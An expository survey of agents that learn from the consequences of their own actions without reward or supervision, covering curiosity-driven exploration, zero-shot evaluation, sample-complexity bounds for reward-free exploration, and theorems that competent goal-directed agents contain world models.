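# Agents that learn from the sensory consequences of their own actions, without reward or supervision: what they can learn and where they fall short

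## What learning without reward or supervision means

An unsupervised agent is a robot or program that acts, observes what follows, and learns from those observations alone. While it learns, nobody labels its data, demonstrates the right behaviour or scores it on a task. In supervised learning, people provide the correct answers, and in ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives a score for how well it is doing. Unsupervised learning usually means finding patterns in a fixed collection of images or text. It needs no answers or scores either, but *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) classes it as passive. An agent is active because its actions affect what data it gets.

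*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with early methods, published from 1991 on, for building a form of curiosity into reinforcement learning. Part of their appeal is practical, since an agent that trains on one reward usually learns one task (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021). Writing a good reward also takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in unexpected ways (*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*; Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023).

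### The agent's loop, with and without reward

A wheeled robot with a camera might explore a small flat containing a ball, a television showing random noise, and a light switch low enough for the robot's bumper to press. At each time step the robot receives an observation (a camera image), chooses an action (forward, back, turn left, turn right) and receives the next observation. A sensory consequence is what the robot observes because of its own action. For example, the image brightens when the robot presses the switch, and the ball rolls when the robot bumps it. The television's flicker also follows every action, but it isn't a sensory consequence because the robot's actions don't cause it.

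The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution μ over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions; in an MDP it gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is an extrinsic reward, a number from outside the agent's learning process that scores how well it does a task. The robot's situation is a little harder because an image taken in the hall does not show whether the kitchen light is on. A partially observable MDP covers such cases by adding a set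 of observations and the probability of each one in each state.

Take away R and five parts remain. The robot's experience is then a list of triples (s, a, s′): where it was, what it did, where it ended up. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) starts from exactly such a dataset. No policy is now better than any other, since nothing ranks them, but the robot can still learn where each policy leads. *CrossBFM* (2026) describes this as learning the dynamics of the agent's own policies, and expresses it through the successor measure, a discounted count of future visits. When the states are separate and countable, the count for a policy π that starts in s is

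M^π(s, s⁺) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s⁺} ],

where the term in braces is 1 whenever the agent is in s⁺ at time t and 0 otherwise. If a reward r arrives later, the value of the policy follows by multiplication: V^π(s) = Σ M^π(s, s⁺) r(s⁺), with the sum running over all states s⁺.

Suppose one of the robot's policies takes it from the hall to the kitchen in one step, to the switch in the next, and keeps it there. With γ = 0.9, the hall gets a count of 1, the kitchen 0.9 and the switch 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. If the owner later assigns 1 point to every step at the switch, the policy's value is 8.1, which can be calculated without running the robot again. If the kitchen earns the points instead, the value is 0.9. But this calculation only evaluates a policy the robot already has. To find the best policy for the new reward, the robot must have learned counts for a family of policies that includes the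 best one, as Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) state in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

### Where the learning signal comes from

Without a task, the robot can still learn by predicting what its camera will show after it pushes the ball. The next image provides the correct answer, so no person has to supply it. Prediction improves the robot's knowledge but gives it no way to choose where to drive next, so it could stay in a corner and learn to predict only that corner well.

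An intrinsic reward fills that gap. It is a number that the agent computes from its own experience and tries to increase, such as the error of its latest prediction. A robot with this reward leaves the corner once it can predict what it will sense there. Schmidhuber holds that such rewards ultimately serve to build a better predictive model, whereas Barto thinks that control came first in evolution and that prediction is useful only because it helps an agent control things.

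A goal or an extrinsic reward may also arrive after the unsupervised learning is over. For example, the owner may show the robot a picture of the ball beside the front door, or start scoring it on how long the lights stay on. The robot then uses this information to choose among things it has already learned, or to start a new phase of learning. Researchers call everything before this point pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), an agent learned to change the pixels in each part of its view, which needs no outside score, but it was not an unsupervised agent because it was also learning from game rewards throughout.

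### Forward and inverse prediction

A forward model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. It is the simplest kind of world model, a learned model of what will follow from a given action in a given situation. An inverse model predicts the action from two successive observations. If the ball is straight ahead in one image and at the right edge in the next, the robot's inverse model should predict that the robot turned left. Both models learn from the same triples, and neither needs labels from a person, because the robot records its own actions.

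Forward prediction of raw images runs into trouble at the television. No model can predict random pixels, so the error there never falls, and a robot that treats error as reward may stay in front of the screen. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, who credit the example to Schmidhuber, proposed to combine the two models. They first train a network φ that turns each image into a short list of numbers, or features, from which an inverse model must recover the action. The television's noise does not help to tell a left turn from a right one, so φ has no reason to encode it. A forward model then predicts features instead of pixels, and the agent's intrinsic reward is its squared error,

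r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) the actual features and η a scaling constant.

There is also a statistical reason to like inverse models. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent in the middle of a small grid. Given the cells before and after a move, only one action fits. Given only the cell before, with the action unknown, four next cells are possible, and a simple model that outputs a single bell curve will centre it between them, on a cell that the agent never reaches. (If the forward model knows the action, this particular grid is easy for it too.)

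However, an inverse model may discard information the agent needs. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover both what the agent can control and what it can't control but is affected by, such as another driver's car. Training a model to recover the action directly encourages it to encode only what the agent can control. A person walking through the flat may block the robot's way, but their movement provides almost no information about which way the robot's wheels just turned, so the inverse model has little reason to encode it.

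### Does an intrinsic reward count as a reward?

A person designs a robot's intrinsic reward, and evolution presumably did the equivalent for animals, so it is debatable whether an agent with such a reward is really unsupervised.

Some people distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward by what the reward formula depends on. For Aubret and colleagues, an extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment that doesn't depend on the agent's past experience, while an intrinsic reward comes from comparing stimuli, regardless of what they mean. For example, a reward for turning on a light is the same at the thousandth press of the switch as at the first, and whoever wrote it had to know what a lit room is. A reward based on prediction error shrinks as the robot gets used to the switch, and its formula doesn't refer to lights or switches. *VendiRL* (2025) points out that a reward that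 depends on the agent's changing network also changes over time, in ways the agent does not observe. Adding an intrinsic reward therefore does not simply restore the reward function that was missing from the Markov decision process (MDP). *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) bases the distinction on the design process. Extrinsic reward comes with the problem and the designer of the learning algorithm cannot change it, whereas intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm.

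Barto doubts that the distinction is so sharp and sees a continuum instead. In an animal, even the reward signal for food arises inside the nervous system, and the same learning process can work with either kind of signal. The best evidence for his view is an experiment that Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simulated grid of 36 cells with two boxes. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and take the food at the very next step, before it escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which depended only on the agent's hunger and on whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed, and counted the meals that agents ate while learning under each one. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The winning function there gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was just opening and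 −0.05 otherwise, so agents practised opening empty boxes for the first half of their lives. This would have looked like play to an observer, although the researchers had selected the reward function by the number of meals it led to.

The result proves that a reward for play can contain information about a task, but not that every intrinsic reward does. All 54,000 candidates referred to boxes and hunger, whereas prediction error has the same formula in any environment. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* calls intrinsic motivation an engineered reward but notes that it needs no advance knowledge of the particular task. The deciding factor therefore seems to be whether the formula, or the way someone chose it, favours the tasks the agent will later face.

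That test also helps with the borderline practice of training agents on many made-up rewards, which Di Ventura and colleagues call "pseudo reward-free" training. No single made-up reward reveals the later task, but the designer chooses the kinds of reward, and the results depend heavily on how well those cover the later tasks.

Nissani (2020), in *Unsupervisedly Learned Representations*, counts even ordinary reinforcement learning as unsupervised when the reward arises naturally, as when a cat escapes a real dog. A simulator can reward the escape only if its picture has already been identified as a dog, so he counts the simulated version as supervised. Few researchers divide the field this way, and the status of natural reward is unsettled. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, still asks what, if anything, in a person corresponds to a reward function. By the common convention,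 which Laskin and colleagues follow, an unsupervised agent may use intrinsic reward but not extrinsic reward. The label "reward-free" is less reliable, since *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) applies it even to agents that learn from expert demonstrations and human preferences.

### Other places where supervision hides

The human choices built into an agent's sensors are the easiest to overlook. If a robot receives the ball's coordinates instead of an image, a person has already decided that the ball is an object and that its position matters. Laskin and colleagues tested agents on simulated bodies with both kinds of input, and most algorithms lost 20–50% of their performance when they had to learn from pixels.

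Resets also help an agent, and can do so even if it receives no signal that a reset has happened. A person who carries the robot back to the hall whenever it gets stuck under the sofa protects it from its worst mistakes and gives it more practice near the hall. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents on Atari video games without showing them when a life or episode ended, but still reset the games.

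The end of an episode can reveal information about the task. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that an agent rewarded only with +1 for each step it stays alive can reach a high score in the game Breakout. The researchers therefore removed the end-of-episode signal from their curiosity experiments. The navigation task used by Pathak and colleagues had a similar problem, since an episode ended when the agent found its target. When they pretrained an agent on curiosity alone in a different map, they fixed the episode length at 2,100 steps.

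Tuning an algorithm's settings against a task score lets the task influence what the agent learns, even though the tuning happens outside the learning run. Laskin and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each algorithm and kept the ones that performed best, which is common practice. If an owner trains fifty robots, each with a different intrinsic reward, and keeps the one that is good at fetching a ball, the owner has used the fetching task fifty times, even though no robot received a reward for fetching.

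Finally, pretrained components need checking because they can bring in human knowledge. An image network trained on photographs that people labelled may let the robot tell a ball from a cushion on its first day. A language model brings in far more of this knowledge, because its training text is full of human goals, plans and explanations.

### Measuring success once a task arrives

Zero-shot control means performing a task after pretraining with no further practice directed at that task. Di Ventura and colleagues use a stricter definition that also rules out planning and any substantial computation. In its purest form, the effort of finding the right policy does not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because some accepted methods search through their learned policies. A robot that spends a minute trying out routes to the ball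 inside its world model meets only the looser definition.

Many zero-shot methods learn features φ(s) and a family of policies, each indexed by a vector z and trained for the reward φ(s)·z. Given a task, the agent takes some states with known rewards and uses ordinary linear regression to find the z that minimises the average of (R(s) − φ(s)·z)². It then runs the policy for that z. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one method of this general type reached about 80% of the performance of agents that had trained fully on the task.

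That figure doesn't include the work of describing the task. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) points out that someone must supply either a formula for the reward or labels for a fair number of states. This is easy in a simulator. For a robot with a camera, a person may have to judge many images, and a single image may not show whether the robot has succeeded. The paper's alternative lets the agent choose what to try while it receives rewards, and it identifies the task within a handful of episodes. This is closer to few-shot adaptation, because the agent is practising the task.

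Few-shot adaptation means learning a task after pretraining from a small amount of task practice. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets that amount at a tenth of the pretraining steps or less. Laskin and colleagues gave agents up to 2 million steps without extrinsic reward, then 100,000 steps with it, and divided the final score by that of an agent that had trained on the task for 2 million steps. Because a good score could come entirely from the task practice, they also gave the same 100,000 steps to a network with random initial weights. In their tests with coordinates as input, this network was competitive with most of the pretrained ones.

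This measure does not count the experience an agent gathers without reward, which is reasonable in a simulator but much less so for a robot whose wheels wear out. It also detects only knowledge that the chosen tasks require. The benchmark's twelve tasks involve standing, moving and reaching, so an agent could learn a great deal about light switches without improving its score. A low score also does not show that pretraining taught the agent little, because the fine-tuning may have failed to use what the agent had learned. Laskin and colleagues suspected that their own procedure had this problem but did not investigate it in depth.

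## Theory: how much experience an agent needs when the task is unknown

An agent that explores before it has a task must prepare for every task it might get. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for measuring how much experience this takes. In reward-free exploration, the agent first acts in an unknown environment for a number of episodes and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. It then receives a reward function, which may be chosen to be as hard as possible for the agent, and must find a near-optimal policy using only its records.

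The proofs use a slightly different MDP from the one in the previous section, with no discounting. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the agent then starts again from the initial state. The transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so it earns at most H per episode. A policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

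The robot in the flat fits this setting if its world is simple enough. Suppose the floor has 25 squares and the robot can face four ways, which makes 100 states. It has four actions and ten steps per episode. Its wheels sometimes slip, so it has to learn the probability of each outcome of an action. Driving at random would be a poor way to learn these probabilities, because some states would rarely be reached. If only one action in four is right at each of the ten steps to a far corner, a random driver gets there about once in 4¹⁰ episodes, or about once in a million.

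### The algorithm, step by step

The agent first needs an exploration policy that covers all the states it can reach. Jin and colleagues build this policy one target at a time, where a target is a state at a particular time step. The agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that is likely to get there. The robot would have 1,000 such problems to solve (100 states times 10 steps). When it reaches a target, it picks an action at random, so that over many visits it tries all four. The exploration policy is a random mixture of the policies learned this way.

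Jin and colleagues ignore states that are too hard to reach, meaning those that every policy reaches with a probability below ε/(2|S|H²), where |S| is the number of states. For the robot, with ε = 0.1, this threshold is 5 in a million. Even if all 1,000 combinations of state and step fell below it, and each was worth the full 10 points, the expected loss from ignoring them would be only 0.05 points.

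Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, replace the separate problems with a single run. In each episode, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s at step h is

1 / (c + N_h(s, a)),

where N_h(s, a) counts how often it has done so before and c is a constant. This is a novelty reward, a relative of the ones that later sections cover in practice, and it fades as the count rises. The exploration policy is the average of the policies from this run. It comes close to minimising

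−Σ log μ_h(s, a),

where μ_h(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step h, and the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. The logarithm makes it very costly to neglect any single combination. As a result, whatever some policy can reach with certainty turns up at least once in about |S||A|H episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors, where |A| is the number of actions. For the robot that is once in 4,000 episodes. A more obvious goal would be to spread the visits as evenly as possible by maximising their entropy, but Jin and colleagues calculated that an existing algorithm for this would need a number of episodes that grows with |S|⁵.

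In the second step, the agent runs the finished exploration policy many times and estimates the transition probabilities by counting:

P̂_h(s′ | s, a) = N_h(s, a, s′) / N_h(s, a).

If the robot has driven forward from one state 1,000 times at step 3 and slipped 80 times, it estimates the probability of slipping there at 8%. A table of these estimates is a simple world model.

The third step begins when someone reveals the reward r. The agent plans backwards from the last time step, without touching the environment again. In Ridel and Cohen's version it calculates

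Q̂_h(s, a) = max{ r_h(s, a) + Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · V̂_{h+1}(s′) − b_h(s, a), 0 },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V̂_{h+1}(s′) is the value of the best action in s′ one step later. The penalty b_h(s, a) is larger for actions the agent has tried less often, which keeps the plan away from places the agent knows poorly. In each state the agent then picks the action with the highest Q̂.

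Jin and colleagues use no such penalty. They prove that, with enough data, every policy's value in the estimated model is within ε of its true value for all rewards at once, which is why their method works for any reward. The estimated value may be up to ε too low for the best policy and up to ε too high for the chosen one, and planning may add another error of up to ε. The chosen policy is therefore at most 3ε worse than the best one.

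### The price of not knowing the task

Ridel and Cohen proved that in the worst case any reward-free algorithm needs a number of episodes of the order of

|S|² |A| H³ / ε²,

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the accuracy. "Of the order of" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. An algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 needs no more than this, so the bound is tight. For an agent that knows its one reward from the start, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that the minimum is of the order of

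|S| |A| H³ / ε².

For the robot, an accuracy of 0.1 is 1% of the 10 points it could earn. If it knows its reward, the formula gives 100 × 4 × 10³ / 0.1², or 40 million episodes. If it doesn't, the formula gives 100² × 4 × 10³ / 0.1², or 4 billion. The extra factor of 100 is the number of states. At ten seconds an episode, the robot would need about 13 years in the first case and almost 1,300 in the second.

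Each formula multiplies a number of things to learn by (H/ε)², which is 10,000 here. Domingues and colleagues' hardest environments explain the smaller formula. The agent chooses how long to wait at the start, then walks down a branching tree and takes a final action at one of the leaves. That action normally leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives 1 point per step until the end, or a bad state, which gives none. Only one combination of moment, leaf and action raises the probability of reaching the good state, by about ε/H. Detecting such a small change takes about (H/ε)² tries per combination, and there are on the order of |S||A|H combinations.

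Without a known reward, the agent also has to learn in much more detail where each action leads. In Jin and colleagues' construction, an action can lead to any of a large number of end states with almost equal probability. A later reward may favour any subset of these states, so the agent must find out which are slightly more likely than the rest. This means learning roughly |S| numbers for each action instead of one. Ridel and Cohen added the option of waiting and let the probabilities change over time, so the agent has to learn them again for each step of the episode. This makes their bound higher than Jin and colleagues' by a factor of H.

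The exponent of H depends on such conventions, but the extra factor of |S| does not. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the probabilities stay the same throughout an episode and that the total reward is at most 1. Their bound is |S|²|A|/ε² episodes, with H only in logarithmic factors. For the robot at the same relative accuracy, that comes to 400 million episodes.

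These numbers describe the worst case, and a robot in a real flat would need much less experience, because driving forward takes it to one of a few nearby squares rather than to any of 100 states with equal probability. Several robots can also explore together. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), a polynomial number of agents exploring in parallel learn the transitions in H rounds. The exploration also has to be done only once, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes it as upfront effort spread over all the agent's later tasks. By the formulas above, learning 100 tasks from scratch would take the robot as much experience as a single reward-free exploration phase.

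### Tasks that someone has fixed in advance

The extra factor of |S| arises because the agent must be ready for any reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement. The agent still explores without seeing any reward, but it only has to be ready for a list of possible rewards that is fixed independently of its data and has length at most polynomial in |S|, |A| and H. If ε is small enough, the agent needs only about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes, the same as for one known reward.

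Random error in the counts explains the difference. Suppose the robot has tried an action n times. For any set of end states chosen beforehand, its estimate of the probability of landing in that set is off by about 1/√n. But a person who knew the true probabilities could look at the counts and reward exactly the states the robot has overcounted. These errors are all overestimates, so they can add up to about √(|S|/n), and the robot needs |S| times as many tries to keep the total error as small as before.

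A list of N rewards lies between these cases. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) give an algorithm for which the experience needed grows only with the logarithm of N, which doubles when N goes from a thousand to a million. They also point out that Jin and colleagues' lower bound requires a number of rewards exponential in |S|. The logarithm of that number is of order |S|, so the extra factor of |S| returns.

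An agent therefore needs very little prior knowledge to avoid the extra experience. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the agent uses the number of tasks while exploring but doesn't know what they are. For a single task, its guarantee matches that of the reward-driven algorithm it is based on, up to logarithmic factors. If a robot's owner can list a thousand tasks it might have to do, the robot can avoid the worst case by knowing only how many tasks are on the list.

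But the proofs don't yet guarantee any saving for the robot in the example. Ridel and Cohen's bound for this setting contains a second term, |S|²|A|H⁴/ε, which comes to 4 billion episodes at an accuracy of 0.1. This term dominates until ε falls below about 1/(|S|H), or 0.001. In Li and colleagues' earlier bound, the second term exceeds 10¹⁷ episodes. Zhang and colleagues' bound has no such term, but it contains H⁵ instead of H³ and also comes to 4 billion episodes. Nobody has shown whether a better algorithm could achieve the saving at moderate accuracy.

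How much experience the agent needs also depends on how it learns about the reward. Jin and colleagues assume that it receives the complete formula. Rupf and colleagues observed, about zero-shot methods, that such a formula is hard to supply outside a simulator. Zhang and colleagues consider an agent that only gets noisy scores for the steps it has recorded. It must estimate all N rewards from the same records, and they proved that the number of episodes it needs keeps growing with log N, so no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

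### Large state spaces

A table of states is impractical for a robot with a camera. If the state includes the picture on the television, the number of states is multiplied by the number of possible pictures, and the bounds above grow with the square of the number of states. The agent has to generalise from situations it has seen to similar ones it hasn't.

The simplest theory of this gives the agent a feature map φ(s, a), which turns each state and action into a list of d numbers. In a linear MDP, these features determine both the transitions and the rewards:

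P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_h.

The agent knows φ from the start but not μ_h or θ_h. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) showed that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for any linear reward, however many states there are. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues lowered this to d²H⁵/ε² in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022). Their agent rewards itself for visiting combinations of features it has rarely seen. They also proved that at least d²H²/ε² episodes are necessary even when the agent knows its reward throughout. Both bounds grow as d², and they suspect that the remaining gap in H comes from their proofs rather than the problem. With 20 features, a horizon of 10 and an accuracy of 0.1, the upper bound is 4 billion episodes and the lower bound is 4 million.

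This result is consistent with the extra factor of |S|, even though an environment with a finite table of states is also a linear MDP, with d = |S||A|. Wagenmaker and colleagues compare the worst cases among all linear MDPs, and the hardest ones for an agent with a known reward are not tables. In them, the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, each of which reveals a little about d unknown numbers, and finding a good action takes about d²/ε² tries. Knowing the reward doesn't help much in those environments, but it still helps an agent whose environment is a small table.

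Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected total reward the agent can still earn after taking action a in state s. A weaker assumption about the features is that only Q* is linear in φ, while the transitions can be anything. Wang and colleagues proved that a reward-free agent may then need on the order of 2^H episodes. A polynomial number is enough if the reward is known and the transitions are deterministic.

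The example is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level. Near the bottom, exactly one of 2^(H−2) choices leads to a special state, where one of two actions wins. The features look much the same wherever the special state is, so an agent without reward can only try the choices one by one. If it has tried too few, it has probably never seen the special state. The agent may learn which path was right from the reward revealed later, but not which action wins. It can no longer explore, so it has to guess the action and is wrong half the time.

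However, even an agent that knows its reward can need exponentially many samples. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows this for environments with a linear Q*, random transitions and exponentially many actions. The result holds even if the best action in every state is better than the rest by a clear margin. The separation between known and unknown rewards is therefore a result about deterministic environments. Reward-free exploration is feasible in a linear MDP because the features already contain information about how the environment works. Someone has to supply those features, so they are another way prior knowledge can enter an agent that appears to learn everything by itself.

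### Deep networks, partial observation and irreversible actions

Most of the agents in the coming sections learn their features with deep networks, and the linear bounds don't apply to them. Steier warns that using these bounds with arbitrary network features can create false confidence. For example, there is no reason to expect the transition probabilities to be linear in the features that Pathak and colleagues train to recover the robot's action. Steier proposes testing features by fitting value functions to them with linear regression, using data from a random policy, and checking whether the errors on new data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are not good enough for the theory. Some researchers have also studied low-rank MDPs, in which suitable linear features exist but the agent has to find them, though the existence of such features is still a strong assumption about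 the environment.

The theorems also assume that the agent sees the full state at every step, which a robot with a camera does not. The robot could treat its whole history of images and actions as the state, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With four actions and only two distinguishable images, there are up to 2¹⁰ × 4⁹ histories by the tenth step, or about 268 million. The reward-free bound grows with the square of the number of states, so it is useless at this size. Steier's survey treats partial observation as a separate problem.

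Irreversible actions are a more basic difficulty. Every algorithm in this section restarts the agent from the initial state after each episode, so a mistake wastes at most H steps. The agent also has to try every action in every state it can reach with reasonable probability, including driving forward at the top of the stairs. This is possible in a simulator, but somebody would have to carry a physical robot back to the start, and perhaps repair it, up to billions of times.

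Without restarts, the guarantee can be impossible to achieve. Suppose the flat has two rooms whose doors lock permanently behind the robot. It can enter only one, so it never learns what the other contains. Suppose its owner later puts a new robot in the hall, with the first robot's records and a reward that depends on the unseen room. No planning method can reliably choose the right door, however long the first robot explored.

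## Theory: whether goal-directed agents need world models, and whether world models supply goals

The agents in the previous section planned with a table of estimated transition probabilities. An agent could instead learn good actions directly, without storing such a table, but if it succeeds at a varied enough set of multi-step goals, it must still have learned a predictive model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models*, and the result holds whatever the agent's design or training. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations, because an agent can always consult the world itself.

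### What the theorem assumes and proves

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards or discounting. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a flat whose doors lock behind a robot. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

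The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into sequences, and the agent may have a choice of several sequences that satisfy the same goal. For example, a robot may have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger, or clean the living room first, then the kitchen, then return. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so this goal has depth 3.

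The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success | best policy).

The number δ is its failure rate. If the best policy completes a difficult errand half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must complete it at least 40% of the time. The theorem states that anyone who can put goals to such an agent can work out an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

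|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent fails less or handles longer goals. The guarantee depends on the product of n − 1 and 1 − δ, so an agent that reaches a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee as a perfect one if its goals are about ten times as long.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If driving forward near the stairs tips the robot over the edge with probability 0.001, the error bound at depth 41 is 0.007, seven times the probability itself. A robot can therefore meet the standard of competence even if its world model leaves out the risk of falling.

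### Reading one probability from the robot's choices

Suppose there is a high doorsill between the hall and the kitchen. When the robot drives at it, it gets over with probability 0.35 and otherwise rolls back. An examiner who doesn't know this number offers the robot a choice:

- turn left now, then try the sill 20 times and get over it at most k times; or
- turn right now, then try the sill 20 times and get over it more than k times.

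The robot can always drive back to the hall for another try, so only the sill's probability affects its chances. With k = 6, the binomial distribution gives a 42% chance of at most six crossings and a 58% chance of more, so a perfect robot turns right. With k = 7, the chances are 60% and 40%, and it turns left. The examiner raises k from 1 until the robot first turns left, at a value called k*, and calculates

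p̂ = (k* − ½) / 20 = 6.5 / 20 = 0.325.

The examiner never has to watch the robot try the sill, because the robot's first turn already reveals the answer. Each try adds two subgoals (drive at the sill from the hall, then end up on the required side) and the first turn adds one, so the goal has depth 41. The theorem allows an error of up to 0.107 here, and the actual error is 0.025.

A less competent robot with δ = 0.2 must still switch at k = 7, because the worse option at 6 or 7 would fall too far short of the better one. With δ = 0.5, it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates between 0.275 and 0.375. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole table.

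Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random actions, without reward. With goals of depth up to 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the agents with the least experience and 0.032 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. Goals deeper than 100 hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining errors were in what the agents had learned. However, these agents had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can extract a model, not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

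The theorem also doesn't prove that an agent uses its model to plan. A huge lookup table with the right action for every goal would contain the same information. But even an agent built on Brooks's view would need that information in some form to handle all these goals.

### Agents with narrower competence

How much the robot needs to know depends on its goals. If it cares only about where its next action will take it, it needs to know which action is most likely to get it to the kitchen, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that we can't infer any limits on a single transition probability from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. For example, if all four actions had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, whether they led to the kitchen with probability 0.01 or 0.99.

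An agent with a single long-term reward is an intermediate case. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) regard the goals in the theorem as unnatural and ask how much can be learned about the environment from the best policy for one ordinary reward function. They start with all possible transition probabilities equally likely. The robot with 100 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. By symmetry, each is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰. That is 200 bits, or |S| log₂ |A| in general, for any reward that is not the same in every state. A full table for this robot contains 39,600 independent probabilities, so 200 bits amount to a very partial world model.

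Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible success rate at each of 100 subgoals in a row achieves only 37% of the best success rate overall. So for these agents, we can't fix a failure rate and then obtain a perfect model by making the goals ever longer.

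Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. A robot that does well on the goals about the sill must model the sill accurately, even if it is completely wrong about the sofa. With 20 tries, their bound on the error is 0.024 if there are no failures and 0.116 if the failure rate is 0.2. More tries cannot bring the second bound below 0.076. Their procedure also needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it suits an examiner who has already measured the sill and wants to check whether the robot models it accurately.

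### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. An agent that flips a coin between left and right gets at least half the best success rate on these goals, so meeting a weaker requirement would reveal nothing. In the sill example with δ = 0.2, the examiner looks for the highest k at which the robot turns right at least as often as left. This k can be 5, 6 or 7, giving estimates of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, whereas a deterministic robot with the same failure rate had only one possible switching point.

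Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for deterministic agents. The examiner can ask whether the robot would rather bet on eight crossings in a row or on 20 failures in a row. The probabilities are 0.35⁸ ≈ 0.00023 and 0.65²⁰ ≈ 0.00018, so a perfect robot chooses the crossings. If the examiner raises the number of crossings to nine, it chooses the failures. These two answers place p between about 0.346 and 0.365. But each bet succeeds about once in 5,000 attempts, so it is hard to see how an agent would learn to choose correctly by practicing them.

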